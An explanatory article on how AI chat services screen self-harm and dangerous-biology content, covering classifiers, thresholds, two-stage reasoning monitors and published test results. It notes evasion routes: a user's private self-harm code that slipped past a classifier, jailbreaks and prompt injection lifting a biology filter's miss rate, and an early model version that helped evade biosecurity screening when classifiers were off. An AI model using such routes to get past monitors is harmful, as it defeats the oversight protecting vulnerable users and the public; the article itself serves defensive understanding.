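# Self-harm and biology in AI content moderation: why they get specialised classifiers and expert review

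## How AI services screen conversations, and the two subjects at issue

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a service's rules and deciding what to do about it. A social network moderates what its users post, while an AI chat company screens both what users type and its own model's replies. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok) have each published some account of how they do this.

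AI services handle too many conversations for people to read them all. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's screening models have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, while keeping computing costs down and not interfering with harmless use. Software therefore makes most of the decisions, and people mainly review what it flags.

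Companies screen for harms such as harassment, fraud, malware and sexual content. OpenAI has said that it puts two others, self-harm and dangerous biology, through an extra stage of review.

### One message through the service

Suppose a user, an hour into a chat about a bad month at work, types, "I don't think I can do this any more." The user may mean the job or staying alive, and the words alone are not enough to tell which.

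The first protection is the chat model's own training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If someone expresses suicidal intent, the model should direct them to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the US or Samaritans in the UK.

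Biology needs a more graded response because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be applied to both medicine and weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) distinguishes explicitly harmful requests, which the company's models should refuse, from dual-use requests about virology or genetic engineering. For dual-use requests, the model gives a high-level answer that an expert can use but leaves out the step-by-step detail and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need.

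Training alone prevents many unsafe responses. On the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with that model, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to the most severe prompts and 0.970 on dual-use prompts. It also answered nearly 98% of benign prompts.

AI models respond less reliably to suicide and self-harm risk in long conversations. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations. The two tests differ in more than length, so length cannot be assumed to explain the whole gap. OpenAI also reports from experience that a model may offer a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

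That is one reason companies add checks outside the chat model, an approach they call defence in depth. Extra layers help only if they do not all fail on the same inputs, so for biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

A classifier is a model that assigns text to a category, usually with a score between 0 and 1. Companies can run one on the user's message before or while the chat model answers, and they use the result in very different ways. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small classifier that looks for possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan) and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. If it flags the message about not being able to go on, a banner with helplines appears and the conversation continues. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, the banner may also offer a digital safety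 plan, a short personal plan for getting through such moments.

xAI uses this layer to turn requests away. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists input filters that reject certain classes of request, among them those involving bioweapons, chemical weapons and self-harm. The filter for restricted chemical and biological knowledge was still in place in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). A third option lies between the banner and the rejection: Anthropic can add instructions behind the scenes that steer the chat model's answer when a classifier detects a likely problem.

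The service then checks the reply, which can be dangerous even if the question looked innocent, or good even if the question looked alarming. But in its guide for outside developers who use its moderation service, OpenAI warns that a refusal may also be flagged, since a careful refusal often discusses the harmful thing it declines to help with.

Timing is also awkward here because chat services show replies as the model writes them. That developer service returns scores for a streamed reply only once the reply is complete. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI has a quicker method in which classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block the reply or let it resume.

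The last layer is action on the account. The user in the example has broken no rule, so the account should stay as it is. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a blocked reply does not by itself indicate a violation. If Anthropic suspects one, it may warn the user, slow or limit access, or suspend or close the account. For biology, OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human one. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, prompt the user to apply for trusted access (a programme that relaxes some restrictions for vetted users) or ban the account.

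Account history matters especially in biology because OpenAI thinks an attacker would need repeated help. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises OpenAI's research as finding that a would-be attacker would probably need to ask questions repeatedly over weeks or months. OpenAI itself presents the need for repeated help as a hypothesis. If it is right, one leaked answer does limited damage, and the pattern across many conversations would reveal the attacker.

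OpenAI's policy on contacting the police also differs between the two subjects. In August 2025 it said that human reviewers could refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others to law enforcement, but that it was not then referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. In June 2025 it had said that it might notify the police in egregious cases of biological misuse. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다* (이, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI suspended users who had obtained detailed answers about biological weapons or poisons but did not separately inform investigators.

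### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The company sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. A text that scores 0.4 is flagged only if the threshold is below 0.4. Wherever the company sets the threshold, the classifier can fail to flag harmful or at-risk content (a false negative, or missed case) or flag harmless content (a false positive, or false alarm).

Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. The invented counts here are for one classifier run on 1,000 messages, of which 50 are true cases, at two thresholds.

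| Threshold | True cases flagged | True cases missed | False alarms | Harmless messages passed | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 910 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| 0.3 | 49 | 1 | 147 | 803 | 49 of 50 (98%) | 49 of 196 (25%) |

Lowering the threshold finds nine more true cases and costs 107 more false alarms. The classifier itself is no better or worse than before; the company has only chosen a different mix of errors. (In live traffic true cases are usually far rarer than one in twenty, which makes precision harder still to keep up.)

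Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. The 147 false alarms would be intolerable if every flag closed an account, but they may do little harm if a flag only shows a helpline or sends the text to a more careful reviewer.

Companies often publish either the rate at which a filter misses harmful requests or the rate at which it blocks harmless ones, but not both. xAI reports that its biology filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge in the company's own test set, and 20% when the prompts also carried a prompt injection, which is text written to subvert the system's instructions. It gives no false alarm rate, so a reader cannot tell how often the filter blocks ordinary biology questions. It gives neither figure for its self-harm filter.

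OpenAI has said, without giving numbers, that its system let through some replies it should have blocked in self-harm and other sensitive conversations. This usually happened because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and the company said it was adjusting the thresholds. Judging by the invented counts, such an adjustment will catch more of the bad replies but also block some good ones.

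### What each subject covers

Self-harm covers suicidal thoughts, plans and intent, and non-suicidal self-injury, in which people hurt themselves without meaning to die. It also covers requests for methods. OpenAI's developer service divides the subject into three categories: content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm; statements by people that they are harming themselves or intend to; and instructions or encouragement to do it. All three include eating disorders, which Anthropic lists separately in its rules.

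These categories combine a person's intent to self-harm, which calls for help, with instructions for self-harm, which the service should not supply. Anthropic's rules reflect this distinction. They prohibit promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm, for instance by seeking methods or ways to hide the behaviour from others, but they do not list saying that one feels suicidal.

OpenAI's general-purpose classifier also performs unevenly across the three self-harm categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a score that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The general self-harm category scored 0.841 and intent 0.826, but instructions scored only 0.673, the second-lowest of the thirteen categories. The tests date from September 2024 and used public data, so they are a poor guide to the company's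 current internal systems. But they suggest that a classifier can be fairly good at recognising self-harm as a subject and noticeably worse at recognising instructions for it, one of the most dangerous kinds of content on that subject.

Biology here means help with making, altering or spreading agents that could cause serious harm, such as pathogens and toxins. Anthropic prohibits designing, producing, acquiring and deploying biological weapons, and separately prohibits work to make an agent more lethal, more transmissible, or harder to detect or treat. OpenAI's "High" risk level concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and its "Critical" level concerns an expert pursuing a new one.

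The biology at issue does not include the general study of disease, but it does include some ordinary laboratory work. For example, OpenAI's monitor restricts some help with troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses, which a vaccine researcher might also want. The public moderation service is little help to developers who want to screen for biology, because it has no category for the subject. The closest is a general category for advice on illicit acts.

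The two subjects differ mainly in who could get hurt. In a self-harm conversation, the user is usually the person at risk, and the service tries to keep them safe and, if possible, get them talking to someone who can help. In a biology conversation, the user may be a danger to many other people, and the service tries to withhold dangerous information. But some users write about a suicidal friend, a few may want to push another person towards suicide, and most people with questions about viruses are presumably students, patients or scientists. The difference still explains why a self-harm flag brings up a helpline, while a biology flag can start an investigation of the account.

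### One design for both

OpenAI handles the two subjects in much the same way, which is a little surprising given that contrast. The company described its process in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025), which announced two freely downloadable models that judge content against a written policy. For domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out content on the subject. A slower model called Safety Reasoner then reviews that content and places the chat model's output in a detailed written taxonomy, whose categories determine how the system should respond.

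OpenAI still uses this system for biology. In September 2026 it described the same two tiers for biological and chemical risks and for cybersecurity, so the treatment is not unique to self-harm and biology. Other companies take different approaches, such as Anthropic's banner and xAI's input filter.

A company may choose a first filter that it knows will raise many false alarms, then pay for a second model to sort through them. Part of the reason must be that both subjects are hard to classify, though a scientist's question about a virus is hard in a different way from a tired person's remark about not being able to go on. The rest depends on how the company weighs the two kinds of error. A missed case may mean one death in self-harm or an epidemic in biology, while false alarms affect people who did nothing wrong, some of whom needed the answer.

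## Rare cases and the arithmetic of error

Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with suicide or pathogens. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. When true cases are this rare, even a filter that makes few mistakes will flag more harmless conversations than dangerous ones, which is a major reason to check flagged conversations a second time.

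### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Using the company's totals at the time, Gizmodo calculated that both rates together represented about 1.2 million people a week and nine million of some 18 billion messages.

The message rate is lower mainly because one conversation is enough to put a user in the weekly count, while all of that user's messages about recipes and spreadsheets still go into the message total. Gizmodo's totals work out to about 22 messages per user per week, so if each at-risk user had sent a single worrying message, the message rate would have been below 0.01%. The actual figure is higher, partly because people in distress presumably return to the subject, and partly because the message definition is wider, including implicit signs and thoughts without any plan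 or intent. Because the definitions differ, dividing nine million by 1.2 million does not give the number of worrying messages per person at risk.

OpenAI gave no rate per conversation, which would probably fall between the other two. Some risk appears only when several messages, or even separate conversations, are read together, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes. A filter that scores one message at a time may miss it.

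OpenAI calls these rates its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially. McBain, Zhang and colleagues write in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (2026) that published estimates of how often people discuss mental health with chatbots "diverge sharply", possibly because they define the subject differently. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new rate. By September 2026 the company claimed more than a billion. If the 0.15% rate still holds, that is 1.5 million people a week.

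### A million conversations

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Applying OpenAI's rate for users to a million conversations gives 1,500 true cases and 998,500 harmless conversations. The first filter has 95% recall and flags 1% of the harmless conversations, so it catches 1,425 true cases and raises 9,985 false alarms. A second stage then reads only the flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the true cases and removes 95% of the false alarms.

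| | True cases kept | True cases lost so far | False alarms left | Precision | Overall recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first filter | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | about 12% | 95% |
| After the second stage | 1,283 | 217 | 499 | about 72% | 85.5% |

Before any filtering, the odds that a conversation is a true case are 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666. A flag multiplies those odds by the filter's recall divided by its false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 95, which brings the odds to about 1 to 7. A multiplier of 95 would be respectable for a classifier, but it isn't enough on its own when true cases are this rare. The second stage multiplies the odds by another 18 (90% divided by 5%), to about 2.6 to 1.

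The same first filter would have a precision of 83% if one conversation in 20 were a true case, and 4.5% if the rate were 0.05%, which is OpenAI's figure for messages. Serious attempts to build a biological weapon must be much rarer than either of these rates. At an invented rate of one in 100,000, about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. In a blinded review of 600 randomly chosen conversations, clinicians found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. A language model that screens conversations for the audit had flagged all six, along with five harmless ones, so its precision was 55%. Its false-alarm rate was about 0.8%, close to the 1% in the example. Its precision was much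 higher than in the example because 1% of the Ash conversations were true cases. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.15%, its precision would have been about 15%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, doesn't show how many of the rare cases a filter misses. A filter that flagged nothing would be right about 99.85% of the million conversations. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a crude keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments.

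At ChatGPT's scale, people could not sort out the false alarms by hand. A 1% false-alarm rate on 18 billion messages a week would produce about 180 million wrong flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with the messages it must review.

### Why the first filter has to catch nearly everything

In the example, the second stage removed most of the false alarms at the price of 142 more missed cases. It had no way to raise recall, because it never saw the 75 cases that the first filter let through. Overall recall is the product of the two stages' recall, here 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If the first filter had found only 80% of the true cases, a flawless reviewer would have left overall recall at 80%. (A company can still recover a missed case by some other route, such as a pattern in the account's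 history.)

The second stage can, however, correct a false alarm from the first, so it makes sense to set the first threshold low and accept the extra reading. Suppose a lower threshold raises the first filter's recall to 99% and its false-alarm rate to 5%. The second stage now has to read 51,410 conversations instead of 11,410. If it performs as well as before, overall recall rises to 89% and final precision falls to 35%. The company finds 54 more true cases, but it has to review 40,000 more conversations and ends up with about 2,000 more false alarms.

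The assumption that the second stage performs as well as before is optimistic, because the conversations it reads are harder than average. The false alarms among them are the harmless conversations that most resemble dangerous ones. A company therefore has to measure its reviewing model on conversations the first filter has flagged, since results on ordinary traffic would overstate the model's accuracy.

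### The threshold rule

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) uses the costs of the two errors to derive the standard rule for how low to set a threshold. Here p is the probability that a conversation is a true case, C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a missed case. We assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

Flagging is a mistake only if the conversation is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the conversation pass is a mistake only if it is a true case, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

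(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the filter should flag any conversation with more than a 50% chance of being a true case. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Right at that threshold, the company accepts 99 false alarms to catch one true case. Precision across all flags will be higher than 1%, because many flagged conversations will be well above the threshold.

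The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers, so a service with several responses needs several thresholds. If the response is to close an account, a missed case might be only four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold would be 20%.

Elkan's full formula also allows correct decisions to have costs. This matters for self-harm because showing a helpline to the right person may not prevent the harm. C_FN should therefore include only the harm that a flag would have averted. If flagging averts only a tenth of the harm, the ratio falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%.

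### Where the rule runs into trouble

The rule requires a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if they match the frequency of true cases, so that one in a hundred texts that score 0.01 is a true case. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, developers can use the theoretical threshold without further tuning if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful enough.

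Rare cases make it hard to get accurate probabilities from a classifier. Developers often train it on a mixture with far more true cases than live traffic contains, because otherwise it would have few examples to learn from. Its scores are then too high in use. Elkan gives a correction for the change in base rate. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of true and harmless cases gives a text a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the corrected odds at a base rate of 0.15% are about 1 to 74, a probability of 1.3%. To flag texts with at least a 1% chance of being true cases, an engineer would set this classifier's threshold at about 0.87. A threshold of 0.01 would flag texts with as little as a 1 in 66,000 chance.

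Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportion of true cases changes between training and use, and that the cases look the same in both, but they may not. One user of the app Ash explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the app's safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in that code.

Some classifiers rank texts in roughly the right order but give scores that are too extreme. For these, Elkan recommends finding a threshold empirically. A large service can at least try this for self-harm, where it has many true cases. For biological weapons it may have hardly any, so experts would be checking the threshold mostly against cases they had made up.

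The costs are even less certain. If a false alarm costs $1 and an epidemic costs $1 trillion, the rule is to flag anything with more than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing an epidemic, which in practice means flagging everything. If the epidemic costs only $1 million, the threshold is about one in a million, still far too small to check against labelled data. A more careful calculation would multiply the cost of the epidemic by the chance that one missed conversation leads to it. That chance must be very small if, as OpenAI supposes, an attacker would need repeated help, but nobody knows how small.

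Elkan also warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. One credit dataset assigns a cost of zero to refusing a bad borrower and one to refusing a good one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. A moderation team would make a similar mistake if it counted the help a blocked scientist lost against the filter and also credited the filter with the help other scientists received. Even with a consistent baseline, somebody has to weigh a death against thousands of interrupted conversations, and these harms fall on different people.

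I would not throw the rule out, since it also works backwards.

A company that flags content when the true probability of a real case reaches 1% is acting as if a missed case were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 10%, it is acting as if a missed case were nine times as bad. People can debate whether those ratios are reasonable without first agreeing on how bad an epidemic would be.

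### Counting the cases that nobody flagged

The worked example used a recall of 95% for the first filter. In live traffic, nobody knows the true figure. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because reviewers can label a sample of the flagged conversations. Recall also depends on the number of missed cases, which are scattered among all the conversations the filter let through.

Wei and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen items reviewers would have to label to estimate the rate of missed cases to within 20%, with 95% confidence. Reviewers would need about 9,500 labels if one unflagged item in 100 is a missed case, and about 96,000 if one in 1,000 is.

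A good filter makes missed cases harder to measure, because it leaves fewer of them to find. In the example, 75 of the 988,590 unflagged conversations are missed cases, or about one in 13,000. By the same formula, reviewers would need to label about 1.27 million conversations, more than the number left unflagged. If they labelled 10,000 instead, they would have nearly an even chance of finding no missed cases. If they found none, the rule of three would put the upper 95% limit on the miss rate at three divided by the sample size, or 0.03%. At that limit, the filter would have missed almost 300 cases, and its recall would be only 83%.

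The Ash audit has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The screening model caught all six true cases, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 54% to 100%. The chatbot also gave crisis resources in all six, and Stamatis and colleagues put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.5% of all conversations. Since only about 1% of the conversations were true cases, that limit would allow failures in about half of them.

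Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling to reduce the labelling needed to look for missed cases. A classifier sorts the unflagged material into groups by score, and reviewers label more items from the groups where the answer is least certain. Weighting the groups by size keeps the estimate unbiased. In their simulations, this method reduced labelling by up to half. Half of 1.27 million is still a lot to label, and in this field clinicians would have to read private conversations to do it.

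A second detector can also find some of the cases the first one missed. In the wider Ash audit of 20,000 conversations, the screening model flagged 800, and clinicians read those that the app's safety classifier had not caught. They confirmed 80 true cases, although the chatbot had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. The classifier therefore missed at least 80 cases, since this review could not find any that both models missed.

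Social networks can use user reports to get some idea of how much their filters miss. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, treat each post that a company left up and then removed after a report as a confirmed miss. With a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall can be at most about 88%, even if every removal was correct. The calculation gives no lower limit, so a shortage of reports does not show that the filter is working well. It also requires the company to count every route by which it removes such posts. The method looks much weaker for AI chats, because a private conversation has no bystanders and a user trying to build a weapon is unlikely to report that the filter failed.

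Outsiders can test moderation systems by planting cases of their own. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent. No parental alerts arrived for these accounts, only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Testers avoid the labelling problem because they know which planted cases are real positives, but they cannot tell from a missing alert whether a classifier failed or a later step held the alert back. Planted cases may also differ from what real users write, as may the test set behind xAI's 3% miss rate on biology.

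Even OpenAI's 0.15% depends on detection, since the company has to find these conversations before it can count them. It warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. In the worked example, where the true rate is 0.15%, counting the first filter's flags would give 1.1%. Counting the flags that remained after the second stage would give 0.18%, which is close to the true rate only because 499 false alarms more than offset 217 missed cases.

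## A topic filter first, a reasoning model second

In OpenAI's two-stage system, a topic filter makes the easy check of whether a text is about biology or self-harm, and a slower model then judges whether texts on those topics are dangerous. The fullest public description covers biology and appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer.

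### From message to decision

Suppose a student asks the agent how flu vaccines are made. The topic filter scores the question on whether it is about biology, without judging the student's purpose. The score will be high here, so the system passes the text to a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the monitor. If the score were below the threshold, the monitor would not run.

The monitor assigns each reply to a category in a taxonomy of biological threats, which runs from general science to weapons work. The system then shows or blocks the reply according to its category. A general account of vaccine manufacture would pass. If the student kept asking and the agent began to write a detailed procedure for altering a virus, the monitor should put that reply in a restricted category, and the system would block it.

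In each turn of a conversation, the system runs these checks on the user's message, the agent's calls to external tools and the final output. If the filter misses a vaguely worded question, it can still flag the reply when that contains many biological terms.

A taxonomy also lets the company apply different rules to different people. Researchers with trusted access can receive detailed dual-use replies that the system blocks for everyone else, but the system still blocks help with weapons for them. The monitor can classify replies the same way for both groups, and only the list of blocked categories has to differ.

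OpenAI has described the same two-step process for self-harm but has not published the self-harm categories. A filter set for high recall would probably flag the message "I don't think I can do this any more." The reasoning model would then assess the chat model's reply, and a sympathetic question about what is wrong ought to pass.

The filter has to recognise only a text's subject. People mostly agree on whether a text is about biology, so a company can label training examples cheaply, even with another model. The labels also stay correct when the company changes which biological help it allows, so a policy change affects only the reasoning stage.

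### Learning a rule from examples, or reading it

A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe under some policy. The policy itself is never part of the input. The classifier learns whatever features separate the two groups, and these may be the wrong ones. If most of the unsafe examples had a threatening tone, the classifier might learn to react to the tone and let through a polite request for the same help. Such a classifier is fast and needs little compute, but developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

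Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal review model, takes the written policy and the content as inputs, reasons through how the policy applies, and then classifies the content. The public version, gpt-oss-safeguard, does the same with any policy a developer supplies. OpenAI gives the example of finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum. When the developer edits the policy, the model applies the new wording to the next post.

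Models need training to do this well. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement fine-tuning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety Reasoner labelled content under policies and earned a reward when its label matched the one human experts had judged correct. The experts' decisions therefore taught it how to reach a verdict from a policy, and it can apply that skill to policies written later.

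OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard gives some idea of how much the training adds. In one internal test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 43.2%.

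Under all-or-nothing marking, a model can score as low as 52% while judging most individual policies correctly. If a text came with five policies and a model had an independent 88% chance of being right on each, it would get all five right only about 53% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies in its test.

The models score much closer together on public datasets. OpenAI reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. On a moderation dataset from 2022, Safety Reasoner scored 82.8%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 82.9%, and the general-purpose model it is based on 80.4%. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages to an open-source chatbot, Safety Reasoner scored 81.3% and GPT-5 scored 81.0%. Neither dataset tests dangerous biology, and the report gives no separate scores for self-harm.

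OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be preferable for more complex risks. This is slightly at odds with its advice, in the same announcement, that reasoning works especially well in nuanced domains that are difficult for smaller classifiers.

The two statements are compatible if what matters most is the supply of labels. The announcement does list a shortage of examples as one reason to use a reasoning model. Real attempts to build a biological weapon are far too rare to fill a training set, so a model that can work from a written policy has an obvious advantage there. Self-harm conversations are common by comparison. With more than a million users a week showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, a large service could collect tens of thousands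 of examples, provided it had enough clinicians with permission to read and label them. So on this ground the argument for a reasoning model is weaker for self-harm than for biology. (OpenAI's concession is about the public model, and Safety Reasoner may compare better.)

A reasoning model also produces a written explanation, which can help a policy writer find ambiguous sentences in the policy. But the explanation may be wrong even when the label is right. OpenAI warns in its report that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was supposed to apply.

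### Time and compute

OpenAI relies most on quick policy changes around a launch. It says it often releases a new model with stricter policies and a relatively large amount of compute for applying them carefully, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in real use. If a strict policy blocks a whole class of harmless questions, editing it takes less time than retraining a classifier. The company would still need to test the edit, since an exception for one kind of question can let through others that nobody meant to allow.

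In October 2025 OpenAI said that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. It didn't name the launches or say what the total includes. If the total covers everything used to run the product, safety reasoning added up to about 19% to the compute needed for everything else. The launches may include image or video products, where Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step, so the figure is weak evidence of how much compute it takes to review text about biology or self-harm.

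OpenAI also has to decide whether the user should wait for the review. For images and for its video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner blocks unsafe output in real time. In some other cases, OpenAI runs it asynchronously, so the user gets a quick answer and the system can intervene afterwards if the review finds something unsafe.

A delayed review may be good enough for a risk that builds up over weeks of questions. It works poorly in a conversation with someone in immediate danger, who may act on a reply before the review ends. OpenAI has not said which kind of review it uses for self-harm.

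The ChatGPT agent had real-time review for biology, but OpenAI noted that a user might still briefly see disallowed information in a summary of the agent's reasoning or a display of its steps, even when the system blocked the final answer. The company thought such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

### The July 2025 tests

The agent's system card is unusual in giving both recall and precision for each stage.

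| | Topic filter | Reasoning monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Separate biology from other subjects | Separate weapons content and substantial dual-use help from other biology |
| Test material | Prompts and replies representing production traffic | Deliberately difficult prompts and replies |
| Labels | Synthetic: biology or not | Manual, by biology experts who cross-calibrated their judgements |
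| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |
| F1 | 0.834 | 0.730 |

OpenAI chose the filter's threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95, so the result of 0.960 was more or less guaranteed. The precision is more informative. At that threshold, about a quarter of the texts the filter passed on had nothing to do with biology.

The filter can combine such high recall with a precision of 0.737 because it looks for any text about biology, which is much more common than dangerous text. Almost all of the biology texts are harmless. If 3% of traffic were about biology (an invented figure), the filter would pass on about 3.9% of all texts, roughly a quarter of them by mistake. The reasoning model would not have to process the other 96%, and the false alarms would only add some extra reading.

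The monitor's mistakes matter more because it determines what gets blocked. Its test set included jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The monitor missed 16% of the dangerous cases in this set, but it would presumably miss a smaller share in a more ordinary mix.

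The monitor's precision is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test set was dangerous. With a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the acceptable cases if half the test set was dangerous, but only about 11% if a fifth was. OpenAI doesn't give the proportion, but it says that it optimised for recall at the expense of precision and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

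Multiplying the two recalls, 0.960 × 0.838, would give the system's overall recall for dangerous biology, about 80%, only if both figures referred to the same dangerous cases.

The filter's 0.960 is for biology in general. A reply full of laboratory detail is probably easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about a cold, so the filter may do better than 0.960 on dangerous replies. But it may do much worse when a user disguises the subject. The test might not show this, because if a model produced the synthetic labels, the disguise could have fooled it too.

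The monitor's 0.838, however, comes from cases OpenAI chose for their difficulty, which lowers the product. The product also leaves out the repeated scans in each turn and the chat model's own refusals. On difficult prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs, the chat model alone gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. The real figure for the whole system could be well above 80%, but the published tests cannot confirm that.

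### Signals from inside the chat model

In 2026 OpenAI added activation classifiers that can pause a reply while the model is writing it, first in GPT-5.6 and then in GPT-6 Astra. The model's activations may reveal meaning that careful wording hides. Reading them can also take little extra computation, since the chat model already produces them.

The drawback is that OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for every chat model, because each model has its own activation patterns. A written policy, by contrast, can carry over between models.

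OpenAI also uses activation classifiers as topic filters, alongside an updated version of the older kind. If any filter flags a text, the system sends it to the reasoning model. At fixed thresholds, adding a filter can only increase recall and false alarms. If two filters each missed 5% of cases and their misses were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both. In practice the share is usually higher, because both filters tend to miss the same difficult cases.

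The results for GPT-5.6 suggest how large that overlap can be. OpenAI tested the two stages together on biology and reported a recall of 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for the model's output and 94.8% overall. Presumably the overall figure counts a case as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the output. If the misses were independent, the system would miss both in only about 1.3% of cases, and overall recall would be nearly 99%. It missed both in 5.2% of cases, about four times as many, so when the system misses a prompt, it often misses the reply too.

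The 94.8% can't be compared with the 80% from multiplying the July 2025 figures, because the test sets are too different. The newer set mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour the company had not seen in use. Specialists and OpenAI employees checked the examples. The GPT-5.6 card also doesn't report precision, so readers can't tell how much harmless biology the system blocked to reach that recall.

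OpenAI used the same kind of test set for Astra. In Astra's system card, it reports that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as it had with GPT-5.5, as it had also reported for GPT-5.6. If the whole system did improve over those releases, the gain probably came from the new filters.

### When one layer fails

The strongest evidence for having separate layers is a recent case in which one of them failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on. With OpenAI's biological classifiers disabled, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused them under the same condition. Every version with the full production safeguards refused these requests throughout the tests.

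So the outer layers made up for a gap in the model's training that OpenAI had apparently not noticed. After SecureBio reported the problem, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task, even without the classifiers. This was only one benchmark, but companies say they need defence in depth for this kind of failure.

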